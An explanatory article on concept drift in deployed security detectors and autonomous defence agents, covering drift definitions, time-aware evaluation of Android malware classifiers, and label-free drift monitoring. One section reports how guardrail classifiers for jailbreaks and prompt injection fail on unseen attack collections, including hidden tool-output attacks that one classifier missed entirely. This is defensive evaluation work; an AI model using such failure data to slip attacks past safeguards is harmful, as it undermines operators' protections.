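# Concept drift in deployed security agents: how to audit and retrain them

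## What concept drift is and how it weakens a security agent

Concept drift is change after a machine-learning model is trained that makes the training data a worse guide to present decisions. It affects most models in long use, including those for credit scoring and sales forecasting. It is a constant problem in computer security because attackers deliberately change their attacks.

Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, describes a detector of ransomware (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment). It uses two inputs, the number of times a program writes to disk and the complexity of its call graph, the map of which functions call which. At training time, a boundary through those two measurements separates ransomware from ordinary programs. Both groups then move as ransomware authors rewrite their code and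 ordinary programs change. Because the boundary stays the same, the detector now classifies some ransomware as harmless and lets it through. Amit, Matherly and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security*, describe the same experience with a newly deployed system, where the world had changed but the model had not.

A learned security system is software that learned from data to recognise or respond to attacks. Examples include malware classifiers, intrusion detectors and guardrails, which are separate classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. A security agent is a learned security system that also acts with little human involvement, for example by blocking traffic or isolating a machine. Drift can do more damage in an agent because no analyst checks a wrong prediction before the agent acts on it. *Towards the Deployment of Realistic Autonomous Cyber Network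 Defence* (Vyas, Mavroudis and Burnap, 2025) describes wrong actions ranging from blocking harmless users' machines to deleting mission-critical documents. Continuous retraining also costs more for agents than for existing detectors, according to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024).

### Inputs, attack frequency and the right answer

Let X stand for what the system measures about an event, such as the features of a file, and Y for the correct label, "attack" or "harmless". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination. Drift has occurred when that distribution differs between two points in time, the definition that Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, adopt. Probability theory splits the joint distribution in two ways:

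P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(X) describes which inputs turn up, P(Y) how common attacks are, and P(Y|X) the right answer for a given input.

A change in P(X) often comes from a change in how data is recorded. *ARENA* (2026), a design for testing whether autonomous defenders carry over from one network to another, describes an attack that stays the same while its record changes from a Windows event log to a Linux audit record. The correct label is still "attack", but the input looks different. IEEE's overview *Concept drift* states that only a change in P(Y|X) harms performance. That is true of an ideal model, but a trained model can also fail on inputs unlike its training data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car detector trained only on pictures of sunny days. Snow does not change what a car is, but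 errors on snowy pictures would not be surprising because the detector has had no examples of cars in snow.

A change in P(Y) alters how common attacks are but not what they look like. For example, when a phishing campaign ends, the share of malicious messages might fall from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. Far lower shares are normal in security, where Amit and colleagues call ratios of one attack to 10,000 harmless cases common.

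P(Y|X) can change when an organisation changes its policy. Take Nmap, a program that scans a network and lists the machines and services on it. The trade outlet Assured Intelligence (2025) counts it among the common "dual-use" tools, which are useful to both administrators and intruders. If one organisation permits its IT staff to run Nmap and another forbids it, identical commands and network packets have different correct labels in the two organisations. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Reliable AI for security in a shifting world*, a summary of research on deployed systems, calls this problem policy discrepancy, where the assumption that every sample has one universal correct label fails. If the first organisation later bans Nmap, the correct label for the same input changes there too.

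Training on more examples of behaviour cannot fix a system whose input lacks the fact that determines the label. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI agents that employees run without approval, compares an AI agent with a harmless program that runs the same script, with the same shell and connection pattern. Only the remote service differs, so a rule based on behaviour alone must flag both or neither. The study's detector separates them by checking whether the connection goes to a language-model provider's address range. In general, when labels depend on policy, the input X has to include the identity or the policy, or else somebody has to adjust the system for each organisation.

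Attackers can change P(Y|X) too. Suppose ransomware developers slow their program's disk writes until its measurements match those of a backup tool. Measurements that used to indicate a harmless program now often indicate an attack. Whether P(Y|X) has changed depends on what the system measures, because another measurement might still tell the two programs apart. A file's label can also change when the file itself hasn't. Researchers often label Android apps with VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) warns that a later re-analysis can move an app from one class to the other.

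These changes overlap. If attacks become rarer but look the same, Bayes' rule lowers P(attack|X) for any ambiguous input, so a change in P(Y) also changes P(Y|X). Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, note that the effects are rarely separable in a finite sample, so security researchers commonly call all of them "concept drift". Other papers use separate terms. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), on network attacks, uses "concept drift" only for changes in the behaviours themselves and "data drift" for changes only in their frequency. *FARM* (2026), on malware families, uses "label drift" for change between classes and "covariate drift" for change within a class, which differs from the usual statistical meaning. Readers comparing results therefore have to check each paper's definition. "Drift" alone covers any change that makes past data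 a worse guide, while concept drift in the strict sense is a change in the correct answer for the same input.

The strict sense is useful because it includes changes that a monitor of the inputs alone cannot detect. Barboza and colleagues model the data as a network of causes and effects, and show that if the mechanism that produces the label changes and none of the measured inputs depends on the label, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The Nmap ban is an example, at least until the staff start to comply.

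### Targets, outputs and the agent's own effect on its data

The target is what a system is meant to recognise or achieve. Its realised outputs are the predictions and actions it produces in operation, together with their results. Either can change without the other. The Nmap ban changed the target, but the detector kept producing the same outputs as the week before, which were now wrong. Steady outputs are therefore poor evidence that a system still works. Outputs may also change sharply after a change of log format, even though the target is the same, and an agent's outputs can change because somebody altered its memory, tools or permissions.

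An agent's outputs also affect the data it later receives. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave the name "performative" to predictions that trigger actions which influence the predicted outcome. In its theory, deploying a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ). Because θ was fitted to older data, the model is probably no longer the best one for D(θ). Retraining on the new data yields a new θ, whose deployment shifts the data again, so the operator must soon retrain again, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out. The loop can settle if it reaches a model that is optimal for the data it produces, but an opponent who benefits from the model's errors has a strong incentive to prevent that.

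An agent may block a range of internet addresses because attacks have come from it. The attackers then move to other addresses, so the next training set contains few attacks from the blocked range. A model trained only on recent data may therefore drop the rule that stopped those attacks. The records are also incomplete, because a blocked event often leaves no evidence of what it would have done. Larger responses disturb the data more. Vyas and colleagues describe containing ransomware that has already spread by disconnecting infected machines, dividing the network into segments, perhaps shutting down access for a time, and then cleaning and restoring systems. Each step changes the traffic the agent receives next.

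*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes performative drift, which a model's predictions cause, from intrinsic drift, which covers all other drift. Ordinary drift detectors cannot tell the two apart. The paper's method replaces some or all of the model's predictions with a fixed pattern that alternates over time, then tests whether similar inputs become more or less frequent in step with the pattern. It worked well on synthetic and partly synthetic data, with false detections in at most 20% of runs. On a live network, the same experiment would require deliberately letting some suspected attacks through, which few operators would accept.

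### How drift unfolds, and what an opponent adds

Cerqueira and colleagues describe a drift by its start and end points, and the distance between them is its width. Sudden drift has zero width, as when a company switches its logging platform over a weekend or a new policy takes effect. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one takes a growing share, as when one malware family displaces another. They also include incremental drift, in which a single pattern keeps changing without a clear before and after. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern, such as year-end backups or an attack campaign that resumes after a pause.

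*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) says that sudden drift is the easiest to detect, and that gradual and recurring drift require methods that use earlier knowledge of the data and the model. For patterns that return, the IEEE overview recommends stored models over fresh retraining, so discarding old versions and old data is risky. A single odd event is not drift, and a system that adapts to every outlier becomes unstable.

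Attackers deliberately seek out a model's weak points, unlike other sources of drift such as seasons and software updates. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection, cites earlier research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools, read the results and modify the code until nothing detects it. The resulting drift is concentrated in the cases the detector gets wrong. The defender also usually moves first. Amit and colleagues observe that attackers can treat the deployed defence as given and may even have a copy to study, so an advance by either side only leads the other to respond.

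*Learn to Adapt* (2022) lists what most drift methods assume: clean new data, drift whose direction, type and scale are known in advance, and immediate feedback for correcting the model. An active opponent undermines all of these assumptions. On two Android datasets, Alam and colleagues found that models' average confidence was consistently lower for malware than for harmless apps, and they take this as a sign that malware drifts more. Detection decays at different rates on different datasets, so the rate needs to be measured for each system.

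### Error rates, and precision that falls by itself

Every decision of a detector falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are attacks it flags, false negatives (FN) attacks it misses, false positives (FP) harmless cases it flags, and true negatives (TN) harmless cases it leaves alone. The usual measures, most of which *SoK* (2023), a survey of industrial intrusion detection, sets out, are ratios of these counts:

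- False negative rate = FN / (TP + FN), the share of attacks missed. Recall, or the detection rate, is one minus this.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases flagged.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Accuracy is nearly useless for judging a security agent when attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a program that labels everything harmless is 99.99% accurate. Papers on drift detection also report precision, recall and F1, but often for drift alarms, and a high F1 for those doesn't measure how many attacks the agent catches.

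Now take a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless events, and give it 100,000 events.

| | 1% of events are attacks | 0.1% of events are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 950 | 95 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 5 |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 49% | 9% |
| F1 score | 0.65 | 0.16 |

The model, its detection rate and its false positive rate are the same in both columns, and only P(Y) has changed. Yet an analyst who used to find a real attack in every second alarm now finds one in every eleven or twelve, and may well conclude that the detector has broken. Restoring 49% precision would require cutting the false positive rate about tenfold, to 0.1%. Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The fallacy is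 to judge an alarm by the detector's error rates alone and forget how rare attacks are.

A real loss of detection can be much harder to notice. If, in the 1% case, the same detector starts to miss 30% of attacks instead of 5%, alarms drop from 1,940 to 1,690 and precision falls from 49% to 41%. Missed attacks rise from 50 to 300, but none of them appears in the alarm queue.

Operators tend to respond to false alarms because they can see them, unlike missed attacks. According to Amit and colleagues, nobody can estimate recall because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, and customers and vendors demand higher confidence to reduce false alarms, which lowers detection. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on the malicious use of built-in system tools, reports far more false positives than expected, attributes them to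 the base rate, and advises accepting them and keeping analysts to review them. That advice suits a detector whose alerts people check, but when an agent makes a false positive, it acts against somebody who did nothing wrong.

An organisation's policy also affects this count. Zhang cites interviews with security analysts who attributed most of their "false positives" to benign triggers, which are correct alerts about behaviour the organisation considers legitimate. The authorised Nmap scan is a benign trigger. Counting it as an error lowers measured precision, and retraining the detector to ignore scans would make it miss an intruder's scans too.

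Rarer attacks, a new policy and a weaker model can all produce the same drop in precision, so the operator needs to find the cause before retraining. The first step is to measure baseline error rates before deployment, on data from after the training period. The operator then monitors inputs and outputs for change, mostly without labels. An audit, which is a planned check of errors or actions against evidence independent of the system, establishes whether the change has done harm and what kind. Only then can the operator decide whether to retrain, adjust a threshold, correct a policy setting or repair a data feed. To retrain, the operator has to obtain fresh labels and build the update, and should release it only after tests confirm that it still catches what the old version caught.

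## Measuring decay before deployment

A baseline has to imitate deployment, where a model is trained on past data and then used on later data. For most published detector scores, researchers instead pool samples from several years, shuffle them, train on most of them and test on the rest. In ten-fold cross-validation, they train and test ten times, using a different tenth of the data as the test set each time.

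Shuffling leaks information about future malware into training because malware comes in families, groups of programs that share code. After a shuffle, nearly every family has members in both the training set and the test set, so the model mostly has to recognise variants of programs it has already seen. A deployed detector must also recognise families that did not exist when its training ended.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on two Android malware detectors. Drebin draws a linear boundary through features such as an app's permissions and the functions it calls, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same features. In ten-fold cross-validation, they reached F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested month by month on apps from 2015 to 2018, they averaged 0.50 and 0.49.

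Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues got an accuracy of about 0.98 from a random 80/20 split of apps dated 2008 to 2020 (*Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection*, 2025). When they trained on a single year and tested on the others, the results varied widely, especially for models trained on the early years. They also cite an earlier classifier, trained on one year of apps, whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

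### TESSERACT's rules for a realistic test

Kan and colleagues set three constraints on a test: time order, matching time windows and a realistic share of malware.

Time order means every training sample predates every test sample. The rule has to cover everything the developer learns from the data, including the choice of features and thresholds. Kan and colleagues used only the 2014 apps to cut more than two million features to 10,000, and tuned the training mix on the last four months of that year.

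The rule also depends on which date a sample carries. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, warn against the modification date inside an app's code file, because attackers can edit it and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. A creation date also misplaces old malware that criminals release again, which the researchers' industry partners still see years later. The researchers recommend the date a market published the app. For an organisation's own detector, the equivalent is the date the file or event arrived. Labels need dates too, since a model trained in March could not have used a label an analyst supplied in June.

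With matching windows, the harmless and malicious samples in each test period come from the same dates. Otherwise a model can separate them by age, for example because the older malicious apps never call a function that Android introduced later. Mismatched windows can lower a model's score as well as raise it. In TESSERACT's experiment, Drebin's F1 was 0.30 with mismatched windows and 0.47 with matching ones.

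The share of malware in the test set has to be close to its share in the wild, though developers may choose any mix for training. Estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 16%, and Kan and colleagues settled on about 10%. Too much malware inflates precision, and F1 with it, through the base-rate effect described earlier. A Drebin model trained on 90% malware scored 0.80 on a test set with the same mix and 0.39 on one with 10% malware.

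The TESSERACT dataset follows these rules with 259,230 apps from January 2014 to December 2018, of which 26,387 are malicious. An app counts as malware if at least four of VirusTotal's antivirus engines flag it and as harmless if none does. The dataset leaves out apps with one to three detections, which makes the test easier than live traffic, where a detector has to classify those apps too. Chow and colleagues calculate that a threshold of four excludes over 56% of the apps with at least one detection in AndroZoo, the archive behind the dataset.

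### Area under time, and what the average hides

A time-ordered test produces one score per period. Area under time (AUT) condenses them into a single number between 0 and 1. For a measure P, such as F1, over N test periods:

AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [P(k) + P(k+1)] / 2, summed over k = 1, …, N − 1

Area under time (AUT) is the mean of a detector's average scores across each pair of neighbouring periods. Suppose a detector's F1 over four periods is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The neighbouring averages are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, and their mean gives an AUT of 0.75.

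The same four scores in reverse order, from a detector that improves, also give 0.75. A detector that scores 0.90 for three periods and zero in the fourth gets 0.75 too, because the formula gives the first and last periods half weight. An operator deciding whether to release the model would want to know which of these three patterns it follows.

Yearly figures from Kan and colleagues, for models trained on 2014 and never updated, show how much a good overall match can conceal:

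| AUT of F1 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | All 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

DeepDrebin was better in the second year and Drebin in the third, although the two detectors look equal over four years. In the last three months, Drebin's score was 0.14. Someone who plans to retrain every year should compare the detectors on the first column and can mostly ignore the last.

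F1 doesn't distinguish missed malware from false positives. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 55%, its AUT over 48 months rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. But missed malware fell from 13,251 apps to 10,409, while false positives rose from 3,201 to 12,053. A security agent that removes whatever it flags would therefore remove nearly four times as many harmless apps.

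Results also depend on the training year, an effect Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". On the TESSERACT apps, Drebin scored 0.63 when they trained it on 2016 and tested it on 2017, but 0.80 when they moved both years forward by one. They recommend training on each year, testing on the next, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUTs. This gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for Drebin and 0.70 ± 0.10 for DeepDrebin, so Drebin is slightly better and steadier. Each period also needs enough attacks to give a meaningful score. December 2016 contains only 75 apps, and leaving out that month raised another detector's average from 0.46 to 0.49.

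AUT doesn't show whether performance rises or falls over time, so Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) add the Theil–Sen slope of monthly F1 in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. This is the median of the slopes between all pairs of months, so a single odd month has little influence. In the four-period example, the slope is −0.10 per period. On Hypercube, a dataset of Android apps from 2021 to 2024, the slope was negative for every method they tested, even though they updated the classifiers each month with newly labelled apps.

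Newer apps are no easier for detectors than older ones. In *DRMD*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on apps from 2021, using Drebin's features, and tested it without updates on apps from 2022 and 2023. Its AUT was 0.61, close to the 0.58 on the TESSERACT apps. Detectors for other file types seem to decay more slowly. Kan and colleagues report an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for Windows programs and 0.97 over ten weeks for PDF files, although ten weeks may be too short for much drift to appear.

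### LAMDA: twelve years of Android apps

The longest public test of this kind is LAMDA. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, without 2015, for which the archive had no usable entries. They trained four types of model on 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a test from the same period, and then tested them on later years without updates. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, had the best F1 on the held-back months. Its mean results were:

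| LightGBM | Held-back months, 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (%) | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| False negative rate (%) | 1.7 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| False positive rate (%) | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Almost all of the loss comes from missed malware. False positives became rarer, which Haque and colleagues attribute to harmless apps changing less than malicious ones. An operator who tracked only false positives would have thought the detector was improving.

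The starting score is slightly inflated for two reasons. The model trained on apps from most of 2014 before it was tested on apps from December 2013, which breaks the time order. Haque and colleagues also built the feature list from apps of all years, whereas a developer in 2014 could have used only the apps available then.

F1 varied widely within the later periods. Its standard deviation, across years and repeated runs, is 28 points for 2016–2017 and 27 for 2018–2025. Because the first of these periods covers only two years, its standard deviation implies an F1 near 88 in 2016 and near 31 in 2017, both far from the mean of 59.5. Scores recovered in 2019–2022, then dropped sharply again between 2023 and 2024. Because the decay was so uneven, an operator could not have extrapolated it from the first few months.

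Part of the spread comes from changes in the share of malware. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless apps a year, so that models would see a wide range of malware, but they couldn't always find enough. Malware made up 48% of the apps in 2022, 15% in 2023, under 2% in 2024 and only 23 of 44,663 apps in 2025. A detector that kept the average error rates for 2018–2025 every year, missing 64.1% of malware and flagging 1.3% of harmless apps, would score an F1 of 0.52 in 2022, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.03 in 2025.

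F1 scores from LAMDA therefore poorly predict how a deployed detector would perform. The false negative rate is better evidence of decay because it does not depend on the class mix, but it too is unreliable when there are few malicious apps. With 23 malicious apps, one more miss raises the rate by over four percentage points.

Performance decays much less on API Graph, an older Android dataset. When Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM on its 2012 apps, F1 fell from 86.0 in 2013 to 66.8 in 2014, then held at 68.2 for 2015–2018. Scores on API Graph also varied far less between years. Herzog and colleagues' slope gave the same ordering, with a severe decline on Hypercube, a mild one on the TESSERACT apps and none on API Graph.

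Some of this stability comes from which apps API Graph includes. Chow and colleagues found that new malware families steadily replaced old ones in the TESSERACT data but not in API Graph over the same years. API Graph also counts an app as malware only if 15 antivirus engines flag it, which favours obvious cases. When the researchers resampled API Graph with a threshold of two, one detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and to 0.68 over the last 18 months.

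The sources of the apps may matter even more. API Graph's harmless apps come almost entirely from Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, a repository of malware samples, so a model can score well by recognising where an app came from. Chow and colleagues demonstrated this on a separate set of apps by training Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from other markets. It scored 0.90 on a test set built the same way, but only 0.08 when they swapped the markets in the test set. Rules about dates would not have revealed this weakness, because the shortcut works in every year.

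### Leaving out whole datasets

The same problem affects guardrails that detect malicious prompts. Developers usually assemble their training data from many public collections, each with its own format. Some collections contain only attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules), and others contain only harmless text, such as office email. A classifier can learn that text formatted like the jailbreaks is malicious and text formatted like the email is harmless.

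Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested for this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains a classifier on all collections but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each collection. Fomin used simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The data came from 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and Fomin merged two closely related collections for the test.

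The measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 with cross-validation that held out whole collections. The gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models.

Averages also hide large differences between collections. Leaving one collection out of the training data lowered the classifier's accuracy on it from 94.5% to 69.1%, while leaving out another lowered accuracy only from 97.9% to 96.7%. At a fixed threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged about 17% of a collection of office emails but only 0.4% of a set of general questions. Classifiers built on different language models also failed on different collections. In one collection of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B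 caught 98.9% of the attacks, and the one built on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which collection a prompt came from, and its 96.6% accuracy confirmed that the shortcut was available. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the samples and removing the signals that identified a collection, failed to close the gap. Fomin does not claim that shortcuts explain the whole gap, because disabling the ones he found barely changed the score.

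Near-duplicates within a single dataset have a similar effect. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector of prompt injection, the insertion of hostile instructions into text that a language model processes. The detector reached 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when the test consisted mostly of three attack types left out of training. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Developers can check for such overlap, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does for published detectors. They can also put near-duplicates in the same fold so that they never end up on both sides of the split.

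A time split estimates how fast a detector decays on the sources it was trained on. If the same customers, log formats and collection methods supply both the past and the future data, a detector that relies on their peculiarities will still pass. A dataset split, which leaves a dataset out of training, estimates how the detector will perform on a new source, such as a new customer or a new tool that an assistant can call. It doesn't measure the rate of decay, because the training data may be newer than the test data.

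A developer with several sources can combine the time and source splits by training on older data from all but one source and testing on newer data from the one left out. If all the datasets were produced in similar ways, the test will understate the loss on a source unlike them. Neither split tests how the detector handles an attacker who studies it and adapts. A guardrail can also decay quickly even on familiar traffic, as a later section shows with a fixed jailbreak detector whose misses rose over time. Moving an autonomous defender to an unfamiliar network is a similar problem, but the developer has to test its actions as well as its predictions.

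### What to store at release

The baseline is only useful later if somebody can reproduce it and compare live results with it. The operator should therefore keep a record with at least the following:

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Time-ordered scores | True and false positives and negatives for each month and each source, with the AUT and slope |
| Output rates | The share of cases flagged, blocked and sent to analysts, and the distribution of the model's scores |
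| Thresholds | Each value, the rule that set it and the data used |
| Test sets | The exact samples, with their sources, dates, labels and the dates of those labels |
| Version | The model, the code that extracts its features, the training period and, for an agent, its tools, permissions and memory |

Raw counts are more useful than ratios because the operator can recalculate precision and F1 from them when the share of attacks changes. The scores should come from several rolling tests. These tests measure earlier models built by the same procedure, since developers normally retrain on all recent data just before release. If developers leave the newest labelled month out of that last training run, they can use it for one test of the released model itself, but the model's training data will be slightly older.

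The record should include the threshold because a model's error rates depend on it. In Fomin's tests, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut false positives from 6.8% to 3.7%, but also cut detection of instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs from 66.7% to 53.1%. Choosing the best threshold separately for each test set makes results look better than any deployed system could achieve. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a prompt-attack detector on 16 public benchmarks, instead uses one threshold for all of them, chosen to give the highest F1 with no more than 1% false positives.

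If the system passes uncertain cases to analysts, the record also needs evidence that its less confident predictions are more likely to be wrong. Herzog and colleagues found that the method with the highest F1 never had the most reliable ranking of uncertain cases. For most of the classifiers they tested, setting aside the least confident predictions lowered F1 on the rest. The operator can check the system's ranking before release by counting how many of each month's errors fall among the cases that analysts would see.

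Stored test sets need their label dates because labels change. Haque and colleagues compared old and current VirusTotal results and found that 5.2% of the 2017 apps they had labelled as malware now counted as benign. For apps from most other years, the figure was below 1%. Without the original labels, an operator who repeats an old test could mistake a change in the labels for a change in the model.

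Output rates are the only part of the record that the operator can compare with live traffic from the first day, without waiting for labels. However, the operator cannot tell from a change in these rates alone what caused it. In the previous section's example, alarms fell by about 13% when the detector began to miss 30% of attacks. Alarms would fall by the same amount, with no loss of detection, if attacks declined from 1% to about 0.73% of events.

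## Detecting drift without labels

The most direct way to detect drift is to watch the error rate. DDM (Drift Detection Method) tracks a classifier's error rate as decisions come in and signals drift when errors become clearly more frequent. Its variant EDDM tracks the average distance between errors, according to the wiki article *Concept drift*. ADWIN (Adaptive Windowing) keeps a window of recent values, typically a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct decision, and warns when the newer values differ significantly from the older ones.

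These methods can be used on errors only if the operator learns soon after each decision whether it was right. In security, operators find this out late or never. *Learn to Adapt* estimates that analysts would need eight hours of continuous work to label 0.01% of a stream of over a million web samples a day.

Without labels, an operator can still monitor the model's inputs, its confidence scores, the share of cases it flags, and its internal representations, which are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. The baseline stored at release gives the normal values. None of these measures can show on its own that detection has worsened. Inputs and alarm rates can change while detection stays just as good, as earlier examples showed, and confidence can stay high when the model is wrong. Internal representations filter out some irrelevant variation, but also any detail that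 the model never learned to use. ADWIN can monitor these measures too, but it then detects changes in them rather than in the error rate.

### Comparing batches of data

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tests three label-free methods on Android malware. The researchers sorted each malware family's samples by date and split them into batches of 50. Smaller batches would reveal drift sooner but gave noisier results, and larger ones were not significantly better.

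Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches by how similar their members are. The similarity of two samples x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their features and σ is the median distance between pairs of samples. Identical samples have a similarity of 1, and very distant ones have a similarity near 0. The test statistic is then

MMD² = mean similarity within the old batch + mean similarity within the new batch − 2 × mean similarity between the batches

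The within-batch means leave out each sample's similarity to itself. If nothing has changed, all three means are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the within-batch means are 0.60 and 0.58 and the cross-batch mean is 0.50, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a value that large. The operator pools the 100 samples, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and recalculates the statistic. If four of 999 such splits give 0.18 or more, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.005. At a significance level of 1%, the operator concludes that the batches differ.

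A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of one batch, and a setting called ν limits the share of that batch that can fall outside. The detector compares the ratio of outliers to inliers between batches. With ν at 0.1, the first batch might have 5 samples outside the boundary and 45 inside, a ratio of 0.11. If the same boundary leaves 12 of the next 50 samples outside, the ratio is 12/38, or 0.32. The rise of 0.21 exceeds a threshold of, say, 0.1, so the detector raises an alarm. The researchers then fit a new boundary to the new batch. They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.6.

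The clustering method groups samples with a fast version of K-means and measures how compact and well separated the groups are. For each sample, a is the average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette coefficient is (b − a) / max(a, b), so a = 2 and b = 5 give 0.6. The researchers clustered batches 1 and 2 together, then batches 2 and 3, and compared the average silhouettes. If the threshold is a drop of 0.1, a fall from 0.45 to 0.30 would raise an alarm.

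These designs can miss slow drift. The MMD test compares each batch with the one before it, so a series of small changes can go undetected. The silhouette may also hardly change if the data move by about the same amount in every batch. An operator can reduce this risk by also comparing new batches with the stored baseline.

Classifiers retrained only after alarms were nearly as accurate as those retrained after every batch. The section on when to retrain examines this comparison. But the setting was easier than live traffic. Each monitored batch contained a single malware family, so the researchers already knew the family of every sample, and the classifiers only had to tell two families apart.

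### How many false alarms to expect

A daily test at a 1% significance level raises a false alarm on about 1% of the days when nothing has changed, or about 3.7 times a year (365 × 0.01). Testing 100 features separately each day produces about 365 false alarms a year, an average of one a day. If the features are independent, 63% of days will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^100). Correlated features produce the same yearly total, but the alarms fall on fewer days.

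The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. A change in any of the 100 features then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is 0.0001 or less, which brings false alarms back to about 3.7 a year. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect, and a permutation test needs at least 9,999 random splits to produce such a small p-value. A single MMD test on all 100 features needs no correction, but its result doesn't show which feature changed.

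This arithmetic covers only alarms due to chance. Weekend traffic also differs from weekday traffic, and with enough events a test will detect differences too small to matter. The operator can set a more useful threshold by replaying past months in which audits found steady error rates, counting the alarms at several thresholds, and choosing a threshold that produces no more alarms than the team has time to investigate.

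### Flagging unfamiliar cases

Batch tests can show that the data have changed, but an analyst also needs to know which cases to inspect. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe a system that flags individual samples from attack families missing from the training data. They argue against relying on an ordinary neural classifier's confidence, which usually comes from softmax, a function that turns the network's scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Softmax confidence measures how well a sample fits one class compared with the others, so a sample that belongs to none of them can still receive a high probability if it fits one much better than the rest.

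CADE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each sample into a few numbers and reconstructs the sample from them. An extra term in the training objective pulls samples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. CADE then works in four steps:

1. It finds the centre of each known class in the compressed space and the distance of each training sample from its class centre.
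2. For each class, it calculates the median of those distances and the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much they typically vary.
3. It measures a new sample's distance d from each centre and calculates |d − median| / MAD.
4. It flags the sample if the result exceeds 3.5 for every known class.

If a class has a median distance of 1.0 and a MAD of 0.2, a sample at distance 1.9 scores 4.5 and lies outside that class. A sample at distance 1.5 scores 2.5 and counts as familiar.

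Yang and colleagues tested CADE on 3,317 Android malware samples from eight families, leaving each family out of training in turn. Its average F1 for recognising the missing family was 0.96, compared with 0.80 for an older system called Transcend and 0.72 for a plain autoencoder. On a security company's collection of Windows malware, CADE trained on 10 families and scored 0.95 when tested on 160 new ones. These scores measure how well CADE recognises new families, not how well it detects attacks.

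CADE did worse when the missing family was FakeInstaller. When it had found every FakeInstaller sample, only 82% of the samples it had flagged belonged to that family. Many of the others were new variants of two known families with little training data. These count as false alarms in the test, though an analyst might well want to see them. CADE also lists the features that distinguish a flagged sample from the nearest known class, which gives the analyst a starting point for investigating it.

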